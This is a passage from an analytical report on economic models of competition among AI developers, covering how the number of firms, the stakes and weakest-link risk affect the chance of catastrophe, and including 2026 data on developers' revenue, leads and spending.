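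There may be a level of looseness beyond which the technology causes a catastrophe. This threshold is the same for every firm, and nobody knows where it is. F(x) is the probability that a system of looseness x passes it. If even one firm's system does, every firm suffers, so the chance of catastrophe depends only on the loosest system.

The historical example is the atomic bomb, where x is the size of the explosion. Some Manhattan Project physicists feared that a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, wrote that it would be better to live under the Nazis than to take any chance of that. He later agreed to go ahead if the chance was below about three in a million.

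A disaster costs each firm 1, and the whole market is worth π to it, so π is the prize-to-survival ratio. The firm's expected payoff is

(1 − F) · share · π − F

where F is the chance of disaster at the loosest firm's level. Compton's first reaction corresponds to π = 0, since no prize could then justify any risk. Firms may have different values of π.

### Why all the firms end up equally loose

Suppose firm A has looser restrictions than firm B. B can loosen its own to match A's and gain customers without adding any danger, because A's system already determines the chance of disaster. So in any equilibrium in which firms choose fixed levels of restriction, they all choose the same level, even if some fear a disaster much more than others.

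Going beyond the common level adds danger. The firm with the highest π has the most to gain from doing so, because it values extra market share most. If that firm prefers to stay at the common level, every other firm does too, so the common level depends only on the firm with the highest π.

An entrant can therefore affect the risk by being more eager than the incumbents, as well as by adding to their number, but a very cautious entrant ends up taking as little care as everyone else. In the later AGI model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a careful government project can encourage private firms to take more care, whereas in this model it could not do so by example.

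It is always an equilibrium for every firm to drop all its restrictions, because a firm that restored its own would lose customers and make nobody safer. There can also be many equilibria between this one and the safest, so Polborn has to say which one firms will reach. Polborn relies on the economist Jack Hirshleifer's argument that when the least careful party determines everyone's safety, the best equilibrium is a natural one for people to settle on. If firms chose their restrictions one after another, only the best equilibrium would remain.

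### What an extra rival changes

To find the safest equilibrium, start with all n firms at the same level and let one of them loosen its restrictions by 1%. Its market share rises by r(n − 1)/n² percentage points, each worth a hundredth of π. The chance of surviving falls by ε percent, where ε is the survival elasticity. For example, if loosening by 1% reduces the chance of survival from 0.6 to 0.588, which is a 2% fall, then ε is 2. In a disaster the firm would lose 1 plus its share of the prize, π/n. It has no reason to loosen further as long as

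(n − 1)/n² · rπ / (1 + π/n) ≤ ε

Three things on the left-hand side affect the danger:

- The fraction (n − 1)/n², familiar from spending per firm in the share contest, falls after the second firm enters, because a firm with many rivals gains less share from a small improvement.
- The product rπ is larger when buyers strongly favour looser systems and when the market is worth more to the firm.
- The term 1 + π/n is what a firm would lose in a disaster. It shrinks as firms are added, since each has a smaller share of the market to lose, and this makes them more reckless.

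With one firm, the left-hand side is zero, so a monopolist chooses a completely safe level, unless the market grows as its product improves.

With two or more firms, entry lowers both the gain from loosening and the loss from a disaster. At π = 0.1, the third firm cuts the gain by 11% but the loss by less than 2%, from 1.05 to 1.03, so all three firms are more careful than two would be. Polborn proves that for π up to 1, each further firm makes the condition for firms to be careful easier to meet. In a typical pollution problem, each polluter bears a smaller part of the damage as the number of polluters grows, but here a disaster destroys every firm, however many there are.

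In Polborn's example, the chance of disaster rises in proportion to looseness, so ε equals F/(1 − F). The chance of disaster in the safest equilibrium is therefore K/(1 + K), where K is the left-hand side of the condition. With π = 0.1 and r = 3, this chance falls from 6.7% with two firms to 6.1% with three and 4.5% with five. With r = 30, it falls from 42% to 39% and 32%.

### Small steps and large ones

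The condition shows only that a firm does not gain from loosening its restrictions a little. In an equilibrium, it must not gain from loosening them a lot either, and the example sometimes fails this test. With five firms and r = 30, the condition gives a 32% chance of disaster. If one firm then loosens its restrictions by 10%, the chance of disaster rises to 35%, but its market share jumps from 20% to 81%. The firm is better off, so the 32% outcome is not an equilibrium.

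The table compares Polborn's formula with the safest level at which no developer gains from a step of any size, assuming the maximum looseness is high enough to allow such steps.

| Number of firms | r = 3: formula | r = 3: no step pays | r = 30: formula | r = 30: no step pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 42% | 42% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 6.1% | 39% | 40% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 4.7% | 32% | 38% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 3.4% | 21% | 34% |

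The chance of disaster still falls with each added firm, but more slowly. At r = 30, ten firms are only somewhat safer than two. A firm with a tenth of the market gains little from a small improvement, but it could still win the other nine tenths, so a large step can tempt it more than it would tempt a firm that already has half.

Decisiveness has a much larger effect than the number of firms in this example. Raising r from 3 to 30 multiplies the chance of disaster by at least six, whatever the number of firms. If r is high enough, every firm drops all its restrictions, however small the prize is compared with survival. For instance, if the chance of disaster at maximum looseness is 50% and π is 0.1, a contest between two firms reaches this point once r exceeds 42.

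### When a third firm makes things worse

The result also depends on π being at most 1. Polborn considers this a mild assumption. At π = 1, a person would be indifferent between surviving without the prize and tossing a coin for either the prize or a catastrophe, and almost everyone would refuse that bet.

The assumption is less secure for companies. The model can also describe disasters short of extinction, such as severe disruption from the sudden loss of most jobs. A new company with no other business might lose little in such a disaster apart from its place in the AI market, so its π could be well above 1.

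Under the formula, adding a firm to n existing firms reduces recklessness only if π is below n² − n − 1. This limit is 1 for the third firm, 5 for the fourth and 11 for the fifth. In the earlier example of a market that grew tenfold, π was 2.5, so with r = 3 the chance of disaster is 45% with two firms, 48% with three, 46% with four and 44% with five. The third firm raises the risk because it leaves each firm with much less to lose. As π becomes very large, the left-hand side of the condition approaches r(n − 1)/n, which rises with every entrant. Firms that care only about the prize therefore become more reckless as their number grows, although the largest increase comes when the second firm enters.

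Which firm enters can matter more than how many firms compete. Suppose two firms with π = 0.1 face a 6.7% chance of disaster at r = 3. If a third firm with π = 0.25 joins them, the chance rises to 13%, because the newcomer is the most eager firm and the others match its level. If the newcomer's π is 0.1 or less, the chance instead falls to 6.1%. Polborn compares markets in which the most eager firm's π is the same, but in a real industry a larger group of firms is more likely to include an unusually eager one.

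### Whether firms reach the safest equilibrium

If all the firms have already dropped their restrictions, adding more firms changes nothing. The number of firms matters only if they settle on a safer level, and Polborn does not model how they would do so.

Mistakes could gradually move firms away from the safest equilibrium. Suppose one firm loosens its restrictions too much, and the others match it before it can correct the error. The new level is also an equilibrium, because a firm that returned to the old one alone would lose customers while the danger stayed the same. If each firm has a 5% chance of making such a mistake in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 10% with two firms and 40% with ten. Extra firms would then make the safest equilibrium safer but harder to maintain. Such mistakes are worth taking seriously because the groups of nine in the lottery experiment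 overspent much more than the pairs did.

Firms might avoid this problem if they could see each other's restrictions and agree to tighten them together. Every firm would gain from returning to the safest equilibrium, and because it is an equilibrium, the agreement would need no penalties once all had returned.

The assumption that only the least safe system matters also helps produce the result. Under it, a third firm that is as careful as the other two adds no risk. If the firms' risks added up instead, three firms could be more dangerous than two, even if each were slightly more careful.

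### If looseness costs money

In the model, a firm can loosen or tighten its restrictions without spending anything. This assumption fits decisions about what an existing AI system may do, but not about how powerful a system to build.

Polborn discusses, without a full model, what would change if x were an investment in the dangerous technology. Firms that value the market about equally would still choose the same x. Firms that value it much less might invest less than the leaders, because catching up would no longer be free. Very high decisiveness would no longer guarantee maximum recklessness if each additional unit of x cost enough. Polborn expects the other main results to hold.

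This seems plausible for the effect of entry. In a share contest with r = 1 and a fixed market, spending per firm also falls with each entrant after the second, so a money cost would probably reinforce the effect.

A firm that neglects safety testing saves money even if it gains no customers. The model leaves out this saving, so its firms have no reason to neglect safety except to gain customers.

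### Releasing early or waiting

Developers also choose when to release a product, and waiting leaves time for testing. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) studies this choice first for a single firm and then for two.

The model has two periods. In the first, a firm can either release its AI product or test it. If it tests, it decides in the second period whether to release. A safe product earns the firm 1 per period. An unsafe one causes an accident, and the firm pays damages and withdraws it. If both firms sell in the same period, each gets half the market and pays half the damages. But a firm that releases a safe product early keeps more than half of the market when a rival joins later.

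Suppose that each product has a 10% chance of being unsafe, that damages are 10 and that testing always detects an unsafe product. Releasing in the first period then brings an average gain of 0.9 and expected damages of 1, for an expected loss of 0.1. Testing is free and would also reveal whether the product is safe, so a single firm would wait and there would be no accident.

Suppose there are two firms and the early firm keeps 62% of the market. The table gives one firm's expected profit over both periods, first when the safety of the two products is unrelated, then when the products are either both safe or both unsafe.

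| First period | Unrelated safety | Identical safety |
|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 0.495 | 0.450 |
| This firm releases, rival waits | 0.492 | 0.458 |
| Both release | 0.445 | 0.400 |
| This firm waits, rival releases | 0.398 | 0.342 |

If safety is unrelated, a firm does best by matching its rival. Both may wait, but if each expects the other to release early, both release early and earn less. Choi and colleagues describe this as a race to the bottom driven by fear of missing out. A rival's early release also reduces a firm's expected loss from releasing early, because the two firms then share the market and the expected first-period loss.

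If the two products are either both safe or both unsafe, each firm does better by releasing early whatever its rival does, so both release early. A safe product is then certain to face a safe rival in the second period, which makes a head start more valuable. Choi and colleagues think this similarity is realistic because many AI systems build on the same few models. Whether the products' safety is identical or unrelated, going from one firm to two can create a danger that did not exist with one, as in Polborn's model. The probability that at least one of the two early products is unsafe is 19% if their safety is unrelated and 10% if it is identical.

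Competition can also delay releases. If testing is unreliable and the products are similar, each firm wants the other to release first, because the rival's experience shows whether its own product is safe. Both may then wait even though they would earn more in total by releasing early. The delay isn't necessarily bad for everyone else. Choi and colleagues find that it is best if neither firm releases early when an accident would harm society enough and the two periods matter equally.

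The model has at most two competing firms, so it does not show what effect a third would have. It also assumes that a firm can withdraw an unsafe product before it causes more harm, which rules out a disaster that ends the market for everyone.

### Paying for safety

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a provider that supplies a language model to m competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. Both the provider and the agencies can pay for extra safety training. The provider's training helps every agency, while an agency's own training helps only itself.

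In this model, fewer accidents mean lower costs, so a safer agency can take customers from its rivals. Agencies therefore spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's total profit. But each agency spends less as m rises, because it sells less and has less to gain from making each sale safer.

The provider spends more as the number of agencies m rises, because more of them benefit from the same training and it recovers part of that benefit through its fees. The total safety training behind each agency's chatbot falls at first, then rises once there are many agencies. In one invented example, the effective amount falls from 4.6 units with two agencies to 2.9 with twelve, then rises to 3.1 with forty. The example assumes that doubling safety training halves the cost of accidents, that the agencies' services are moderately similar, that the provider's training counts as its square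 root, and that bargaining power is equal. The later rise is small because the provider's benefit levels off as each agency sells less.

These results concern the number of businesses that use AI, not the number that develop it. Tsoy also sketches a market with several providers and concludes that the number of providers should not change safety spending much. An alternative supplier lets the agencies negotiate lower fees, but it doesn't change the value of an additional safety investment.

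That argument seems incomplete. If several providers split the agencies, each provider's training helps fewer customers, so each has less reason to pay for it. A unit of training can reduce accidents at all twelve agencies if one provider serves them all, but at only four if three providers split them equally and don't share data or methods. Entry could therefore lower safety spending per system even though every customer prefers a safer product.

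The model covers errors such as bad advice or offensive replies, and Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risks. A travel agency has a commercial reason to prevent such errors because it loses customers when its own chatbot makes them. When one firm's system can harm every firm, as in Polborn's model, a more careful firm gets no such advantage over its rivals.

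## Why do the two kinds of model disagree?

Most race models find that extra teams make a disaster more likely. In Polborn's model of firms that share a market, a third or fourth rival usually makes a disaster less likely. The two kinds of model differ in several ways, including whose system can cause the disaster and how much each firm has to lose. The simple contest below varies these features one at a time. The contest and its figures are original to this report.

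### One contest, three ways to add up danger

Suppose n equal firms each choose a capability x, which costs them no money. Firm i receives a fraction x_i / Σx of a market worth V. It also has other assets worth L, and a disaster would cost it everything. The prize-to-survival ratio, π, is therefore V/L. Each unit of capability creates hazard at a rate h, so a system with capability x has a hazard of hx. If the total hazard is H, firm i's expected payoff is

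e^(−H) · (L + V · x_i / Σx)

The total depends on which systems can cause the disaster:

- Every system counts. The hazards add up, so H is h times the sum of all the firms' capabilities.
- Only the most dangerous system counts. H is h times the largest capability.
- Only the winner's system counts. One firm takes the whole market, with a probability equal to its fraction of total capability, and nobody uses the other systems. H is h times the winner's capability, and the losers keep L if there is no disaster.

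To find the equilibrium, start with all the firms at the same capability and let one of them add 1%. Its share, or its chance of winning, rises by (n − 1)/n² percentage points. If every system counts, or if only the most dangerous one does, the firm also raises the total hazard by a hundredth of hx, and it would lose L + V/n in a disaster. If only the winner's system counts, the extra hazard matters only when the firm wins, which happens one time in n, but the firm would then lose L + V. The firm stops adding capability when the gain equals the loss, and the hazard of each system is then

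(n − 1)π / (n(n + π)), if every system counts or only the most dangerous one does

(n − 1)π / (n(1 + π)), if only the winner's system counts

When every system counts, the total is n times the hazard of one system, or (n − 1)π / (n + π). In the other two cases, the total is the hazard of a single system. For π = 0.1, the total hazards are:

| Number of firms | Every system counts | Only the most dangerous counts | Only the winner's counts |
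|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.048 | 0.024 | 0.045 |
| 3 | 0.065 | 0.022 | 0.061 |
| 5 | 0.078 | 0.016 | 0.073 |
| 10 | 0.089 | 0.009 | 0.082 |

When only the most dangerous system counts toward risk, any higher common level of capability is also an equilibrium, so the table gives the least risky equilibrium. No firm gains from a large step beyond the levels in the table, unlike in Polborn's example with r = 30.

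In all three cases, a single firm would create no danger because it already has the whole market, while the entry of a second firm always creates some. The cases differ only in what happens when a third or later firm enters.

### What later firms change

Firms behave the same way whether the total hazard depends on every system or only on the most dangerous one. Each system has a hazard of 0.024 with two firms and 0.009 with ten. As in Polborn's model, each firm becomes more careful as the number of firms grows, because a small improvement wins less extra market share. With ten firms, the total hazard is 0.089 if the systems' hazards add up, but only 0.009 if just the most dangerous system matters. So we can't tell whether the world is becoming safer just from seeing every developer become more careful as the industry grows.

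When only the winner's system counts, each of ten firms chooses a hazard of 0.082, about nine times as high as in the other two cases. As the number of firms rises from two to ten, the gain from an extra 1% of capability falls by 64%, but the chance that a firm wins, and that its own hazard therefore matters, falls by 80%, so each firm becomes less careful. The hazard levels off at π/(1 + π), or 0.091, as more firms enter. In Armstrong and colleagues' race, too, only the winner's system counts, but the gain from cutting corners doesn't shrink, so disaster becomes almost certain as teams are added.

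The total is slightly higher when every system counts than when only the winner's system counts, because a firm that shares the market has less to lose than one that has won all of it.

### What the firms have to lose

With π = 10, the market is worth ten times as much to a firm as everything else it would lose. The hazards are then large, so the table gives the chance of a disaster:

| Number of firms | Every system counts | Only the most dangerous counts | Only the winner's counts |
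|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56.5% | 34.1% | 36.5% |
| 3 | 78.5% | 40.1% | 45.5% |
| 4 | 88.3% | 41.5% | 49.4% |
| 5 | 93.1% | 41.3% | 51.7% |
| 10 | 98.9% | 36.2% | 55.9% |

When only the most dangerous system counts, the chance of a disaster now rises with the number of firms up to four, then falls. With two firms, each would lose L plus half of the market in a disaster, or 6L. With four, each would lose only 3.5L. This loss falls by 42% from two firms to four, while the gain from extra capability falls by only 25%, so the firms become more reckless. From four firms to ten, the gain falls by 52% and the loss by 43%, so they become more careful again. In general, the danger peaks at about 1 + √(1 + π) firms, which is two firms when π = 0.1 and eleven when π = 99.

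A firm with no other assets has an infinite π. If only the most dangerous system counts, the hazard is then (n − 1)/n, which rises from 0.5 with two firms to 0.9 with ten. Firms in *Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, lose only their profits in a disaster. This explains why extra firms increased the danger in the earlier example based on that paper, even though only the leader's technology creates hazard in its model. In their later paper, Fudenberg and Koh remark that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms also took into account the losses of the rest of society.

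The ratio also makes it possible to compare Polborn's numbers with those of the race model. In the winner's case, a firm that wins safely has L + V and a firm that loses has L. If the winner's payoff is set to 1, the loser's is 1/(1 + π), so enmity in the sense of Armstrong and colleagues is

e = π / (1 + π)

"Racing to the Precipice" plots results for enmities of 1 and 0.5, equivalent to an infinite π and a π of 1. Polborn's main example has π = 0.1, equivalent to an enmity of 1/11. In the race model with that enmity, μ = 1 and no knowledge of anyone's capability, all teams in a race of up to eleven would choose complete safety. Part of the disagreement therefore comes from the stakes in the examples rather than from the models' structure.

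The stakes can matter more than the number of firms. When every system counts, two firms with π = 0.2 create a total hazard of 0.091, more than ten firms create with π = 0.1. So if the AI market doubled in value while developers' other possible losses stayed the same, two developers would create at least as much risk as ten did before.

It is unclear what π is for a real developer. In a catastrophe that killed its owners and staff, L would include their lives, and π would probably be small. For lesser harms, π could be much larger. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, companies have fewer incentives to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and many harms affect people outside the company. A developer that expects others to bear most of the damage has a small L, even if the total damage is large.

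### Weakest links

The case where only the most dangerous system counts resembles an older problem about public goods, which benefit everyone whether or not they helped to provide them. The economist Jack Hirshleifer imagined a low-lying island, Anarchia, where each resident builds a stretch of dyke against the rising sea. The lowest stretch determines how well everyone is protected, because the whole island floods once the sea gets over it. Economists call this a weakest-link good. In an AI market, a developer with loose restrictions is like a resident who builds a low stretch of dyke.

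Residents have no reason to build higher than their neighbours. In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, a correction to his original paper, Hirshleifer (1985) shows two residents matching each other's heights up to the height the less willing one prefers. Every common height up to that point is an equilibrium, and Hirshleifer expects the residents to settle on the highest. Polborn relies on this argument to pick out the safest equilibrium.

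Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, compares weakest links with goods that depend on the sum of everyone's efforts, such as a single wall with many builders. He finds that if people are identical, adding more of them does not change the equilibrium in either case. With a weakest link, people provide the amount that is best for the group. When efforts add up, the best amount rises with the size of the group, but the amount people provide does not.

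In Varian's model, people have no market to win, and adding more of them does not make them more careful. The weakest link alone therefore does not explain why danger falls with entry in Polborn's model. Firms there also compete for market share, and a firm with more rivals gains less share by loosening its restrictions, so entry makes firms more careful. Because danger depends only on the least careful firm, an equally careful entrant adds none of its own.

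Varian finds that when effort costs some people more than others, weakest-link systems become less reliable as the group grows, because a larger group is more likely to include someone for whom effort is very costly. In the contest, firms differ in their stakes instead, and the most eager firm sets everyone's level. Suppose each firm has a 10% chance of being eager, with π = 0.25, and otherwise has π = 0.1. The average hazard is 0.030 with two or three firms, 0.025 with five and 0.017 with ten, so entry still helps. If eager firms instead have π = 1, the average rises from 0.051 with two firms to 0.064 with five and is still 0.056 with ten. Whether extra firms help in a mixed industry therefore depends on how high the eager firms' stakes are.

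A group may also fail to reach its best equilibrium, as Polborn's firms can. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (1989) reports that people's choices strongly confirmed the theory when they moved one after another, but that they made only some progress towards the ideal when they moved at the same time. Developers that can see each other's releases are closer to moving one after another than developers that decide in secret. Varian writes that a legal standard of care can help, because it gives everyone the same point to settle on.

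Brooks, in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, objects that a resident of Anarchia could build a dyke around their own land. If two people each own half of a square island, each has a coast as long as two of the island's sides. Enclosing one's own half takes a dyke three sides long, which costs 50% more but removes the need to rely on the neighbour's dyke. No developer can protect itself in this way from a disaster that destroys the industry, but it may be able to protect itself from something smaller. If a rival's product fails and the public loses trust, for example, it could show customers that its own product is different. Because a danger of that kind is only partly shared, a firm can gain from being careful.

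### Which case fits which danger

Accidents and misuse fit the case in which every system counts if each released model creates its own opportunity for harm. Two models may have different flaws in their safeguards, so an attacker who fails with one may succeed with the other. If each has a hazard of 0.05, the total is 0.10. But if attackers would all choose the model with the loosest restrictions, a second model that is equally capable and no looser adds little risk, and only the most dangerous model counts.

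If the threshold is the same for everyone, it also follows that only the most dangerous system matters. Polborn points out that in any physical model of a nuclear explosion, the atmosphere either ignites or does not, so the uncertainty is about whether the physicists have the right model. He adds that an early hydrogen bomb test was two and a half times as powerful as predicted because the designers had misjudged the effect of one isotope of lithium. Another team using the same calculation would have made the same mistake, and a second bomb of the same size would have added no uncertainty. AI developers that use similar methods may likewise share a misunderstanding about when a system becomes uncontrollable.

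The case with a single winner requires one system to be decisive, for example because the first developer to reach some level of capability can prevent the others from deploying their systems. It doesn't fit a market in which several developers sell comparable products, although such a market could exist for years before one developer builds a decisive system.

Real dangers are probably partly specific to each system and partly shared. Suppose that a fraction w of each system's hazard is specific to that system and the rest comes from a threshold that all systems share. The specific parts add up, and the shared part counts once, at the level of the most dangerous system. Hirshleifer proposed a similar class of rules, which rank people's contributions by size and weight each rank separately. In the least risky equilibrium, the total is the hazard of one system multiplied by 1 + w(n − 1). With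 π = 0.1 and w = 0.25, the total is 0.030 with two firms, 0.032 with three, 0.031 with five and 0.029 with ten, so the number of firms hardly matters. A third firm raises the total if w is above 12%, and ten firms are more dangerous than two if w is above 26%. The effect of entry can therefore change direction even when most of the danger is shared.

Even this may be too favourable to entry. Cornes (2007), in *Weak Links, Good Shots*, studies "weaker-link" goods, which include Hirshleifer's weakest link as an extreme case. Short of that extreme, there is only one equilibrium. A rule of this sort for the contest is

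H = h · (Σ x_j^p)^(1/p)

When p = 1, every system contributes to H. As p grows, H approaches the hazard of the most dangerous system alone. This is roughly what happens if random differences between systems, which developers cannot control, partly determine which system is most dangerous.

For any value of p, there is only one common level of capability at which no firm wants to change its own. The total hazard at that level is (n − 1)π / (n + π), the same as when every system counts. At p = 10, for example, three equal systems are together only 12% more dangerous than one, yet the total hazard with three firms is 0.065, not 0.022, and it rises with each new entrant.

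The reason is that the firms share responsibility for the danger. When three firms are level and one adds 1% to its capability, the combined hazard rises by only a third of 1%, because either of the other systems may still turn out to be the most dangerous. Under the strict rule it rises by the full 1%, which makes the firm more cautious. Polborn's result thus requires a firm with even a tiny lead to be responsible for all of the extra danger. No AI developer can currently measure the danger of its systems that precisely, so this seems a weak basis for expecting more rivals to improve safety.

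*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* compares a fixed hazard for the whole industry with a fixed hazard for each developer, because it is uncertain how danger adds up across developers.

### Unequal firms, time and money

The contest has equal firms, a single period and no money cost. Unequal firms are easy to include when every system counts. If firm i has its own ratio π_i, the total hazard is

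(n − 1) / (1 + Σ 1/π_i)

where n and the sum include only the firms that take part, and a firm stays out if its π_i is below the total. Two firms with π = 0.1 create a total hazard of 0.048. A very cautious third firm, with π = 0.04, would stay out and change nothing. A third firm with π = 0.25 takes 63% of the market and raises the total to 0.080, while the incumbents cut their own hazards from 0.024 to 0.015 each. When only the most dangerous system counts, the incumbents respond to the same newcomer in the opposite way. They match its level, which raises each system's hazard from 0.024 to 0.051.

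In a one-period model, firms cannot respond to each other, and how long a danger lasts makes no difference. In *Racing to Ruin*, the danger ends when both firms stop. In Fudenberg and Koh's later model, a system that is ahead of current safety knowledge remains dangerous during a pause, until safety research catches up. When the firms in that model hold back, the one behind still races to catch up because its progress adds no danger, while the leader advances only to a chosen distance above the safety threshold and then pauses. An entrant that starts far behind would also add no danger at first, but the leader may have a new reason to move ahead once the entrant has caught up.

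The money cost matters most, because it can reverse the result when only the winner's system counts. Suppose that a unit of capability costs h(L + V), equal to the winner's expected loss from the danger it creates. With π = 0.1, the hazard of the winner's system is then 0.015 with two or three firms, 0.012 with five and 0.007 with ten. It falls because each firm buys less capability as its chance of winning shrinks, just as in the share contest with spending alone. If every system counts, the total hazard still rises, from 0.023 with two firms to 0.042 with ten. If only the most dangerous system counts, the hazard still falls.

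Extra teams therefore make the winner more dangerous only if fear of a disaster limits capability more than money does. Race models usually meet this condition because their teams get ahead by dropping precautions, which costs them nothing. The race result also applies when a developer gets ahead this way, for instance by skipping tests. But if the danger comes mainly from the size of a training run that costs billions of dollars, an extra rival could make each run smaller and the one decisive system less dangerous.

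## Does the AI industry behave like a share contest?

Several AI developers now earn revenue at the same time, as firms in a share contest do. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was about $17 billion and OpenAI's was $10 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*. But developers and their investors are also spending to win a much larger market that may exist in a few years, and nobody knows whether developers will share that market.

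### How developers divide the revenue

| Quarter of 2026 | OpenAI ($ billion) | Anthropic ($ billion) | Anthropic's part of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5.7 | 4.7 | 45% |
| Second | 6.7 | 11.5 | 63% |
| Third | 10.0 | 17.0 | 63% |

OpenAI's figures come from Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Is Public*, which took them from The Information. Anthropic's figures for the first two quarters follow from the growth rates in a Russian press report, *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026). They agree with the $16.3 billion for the first half of the year in Anthropic's S-1, the document a company files before it sells shares to the public, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.

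OpenAI's share of the combined revenue fell from 55% to 37% in two quarters, but its own revenue rose by 75%. In a winner-take-all contest, the loser's revenue could not have grown.

Anthropic and OpenAI count revenue differently. Anthropic includes everything that cloud companies earn by reselling its models, while OpenAI includes only its own part of some of those sales. In September, a figure of $70 billion circulated for OpenAI's run rate, which is recent revenue extrapolated to a year. OpenAI's own revenue was about $50 billion, and partners' sales explained the gap, according to Freedom Bunker's *From Bad To Worse* (2026), a hostile commentary that relays a Wall Street Journal report. Anthropic's run rate was $81 billion as of November, according to Ehsan's *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (2026). OpenAI therefore has 38% of the combined run rate by its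 own method of counting, and about 46% if partners' sales count for both companies.

Surveys of business customers also cover other developers, but they disagree about who leads. The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures (2025) estimated that Anthropic had 32% of business usage in mid-2025, OpenAI 25%, Google 20%, Meta 9% and the Chinese developer DeepSeek 1%. OpenAI had held 50% at the end of 2023. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, by the venture capital firm a16z, found that OpenAI received about 56% of what large companies spent on models. Menlo is a major investor in Anthropic and surveyed only 150 people, as TechBriefly's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in enterprise AI market* (2025) points out. Both rankings could be right, because Menlo measured usage and a16z measured spending.

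EMARKETER's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality* reports that 100 chief information officers surveyed by a16z expected OpenAI to have 53% of the market in 2026 and Anthropic and Google 18% each. Anthropic's revenue has since passed OpenAI's. If the buyers could not foresee this, the developers probably could not either, yet the equilibria in the models assume that firms judge their prospects correctly.

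Many customers also buy from more than one developer. In a panel of about 1,000 companies that a16z cites, around 85% used OpenAI and nearly 55% used Anthropic. Tullock's formula divides a fixed total, so it describes spending better than usage. Leppälä's contest, in which several contestants can each win a prize, is closer to a market where customers use two suppliers.

### How long a lead lasts

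The Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many tests of AI models into one score. GPT-4 led it for about a year, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Since then the lead has changed 17 times, and the median time in the lead has been about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

These figures count models, so they include a change of leader whenever a company overtakes its own model. Some leads may also be noise. Epoch AI, the research organisation that compiles the index, gives Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 144.6 on 31 March 2025 and OpenAI's o3 147.1 sixteen days later, but the scores' uncertainty ranges overlap. The highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, or roughly two points every seven weeks.

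Some, but not all, customers switch in response to these small leads. OpenAI's share of what businesses spend on the two companies rose from about 20% in January 2026 to nearly 60% in the weeks after GPT-6 came out in September, then fell back to the mid-30s, according to Freedom Bunker. The figures come from OpenRouter, a service that makes it easy to switch between models, so they probably overstate how readily customers switch in the market as a whole.

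Swings of this size could mean that the market is very decisive or that the products differed a great deal in quality. If GPT-6 was 10% better than its rival, a 60% share implies a decisiveness (r) of a little over 4. If it was 50% better, r is only 1. No one can tell which value is right, because an index score of 150 is 10% higher than 136, but that does not mean the product is 10% better in the sense the formula requires. The value of r matters because two equal firms compete away the entire prize once it reaches 2.

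### How many developers are near the frontier

By a strict count, the number of developers at the frontier has grown from one to at least three. OpenAI alone held the top score for most of 2023, and Anthropic and Google have each held it since.

A looser count includes more developers, but its membership changes from month to month. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. It also estimates that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026.

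A developer near the frontier can still have very few customers. DeepSeek had only 1% of business usage in Menlo's survey, despite a launch that drew wide attention. Buyers may distrust a Chinese supplier, or developers may lose many customers over small gaps in capability. In either case, the number of capable developers overstates the number of serious competitors for market share.

Developers with few customers can still affect the others by driving down prices. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI has cut prices aggressively, and the investor Dan Niles, quoted in Asianet Newsable, sees price competition increasing. The simple contest model omits this effect because it treats the value of the market, the prize, as fixed. In that model, adding a fifth equal firm raises total spending from 75% to 80% of the prize. But if the new firm also lowers prices enough to shrink the prize by more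 than 6.25%, total spending falls.

### What the developers and their backers spend

The largest published totals cover big technology companies, which build data centres for their own models and for other developers. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta spent roughly $250 billion on capital investment in 2024, according to their accounts. They spent $410 billion in 2025 and planned about $725 billion for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). The average per company would rise from about $60 billion in 2024 to about $180 billion in 2026, although some of this money pays for warehouses and ordinary cloud services.

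Anthropic spent $7.3 billion on computing in 2025, when its revenue was $4.6 billion, and it spent more on computing in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. These figures are from the company's S-1, as reported in thezvi's blog post *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by June and still held $131.7 billion of it, so the size of its funding rounds is a poor measure of its effort so far.

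Future commitments are much larger. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* reports that Anthropic has agreed to buy $475 billion of computing over the next decade, and thezvi puts its total commitments at roughly $800 billion. OpenAI's commitments come to around $750 billion by the end of the decade, according to Freedom Bunker. Anthropic cannot cancel most of its agreements, so they are closer to the lump sum in Loury's patent race than to the running cost in Lee and Wilde's.

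### Why rising spending settles little

Spending per firm and total spending have both risen as more developers reached the frontier. A share contest with a fixed prize does not predict this, but the expected market also grew. *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025 and then rose from $30 billion to $105 billion by August 2026.

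Growth on this scale hides any effect of entry. With four equal firms and a market that grows 2.9 times, total spending also grows 2.9 times, about as much as the four technology companies' spending grew between 2024 and 2026. If a fifth equal firm also enters, total spending grows 3.1 times. The fifth firm raises total spending by less than 7%, far less than any error in estimating how big a market investors expect.

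Rising spending doesn't confirm the model either, because spending in a lottery contest or an all-pay auction also rises in step with the prize.

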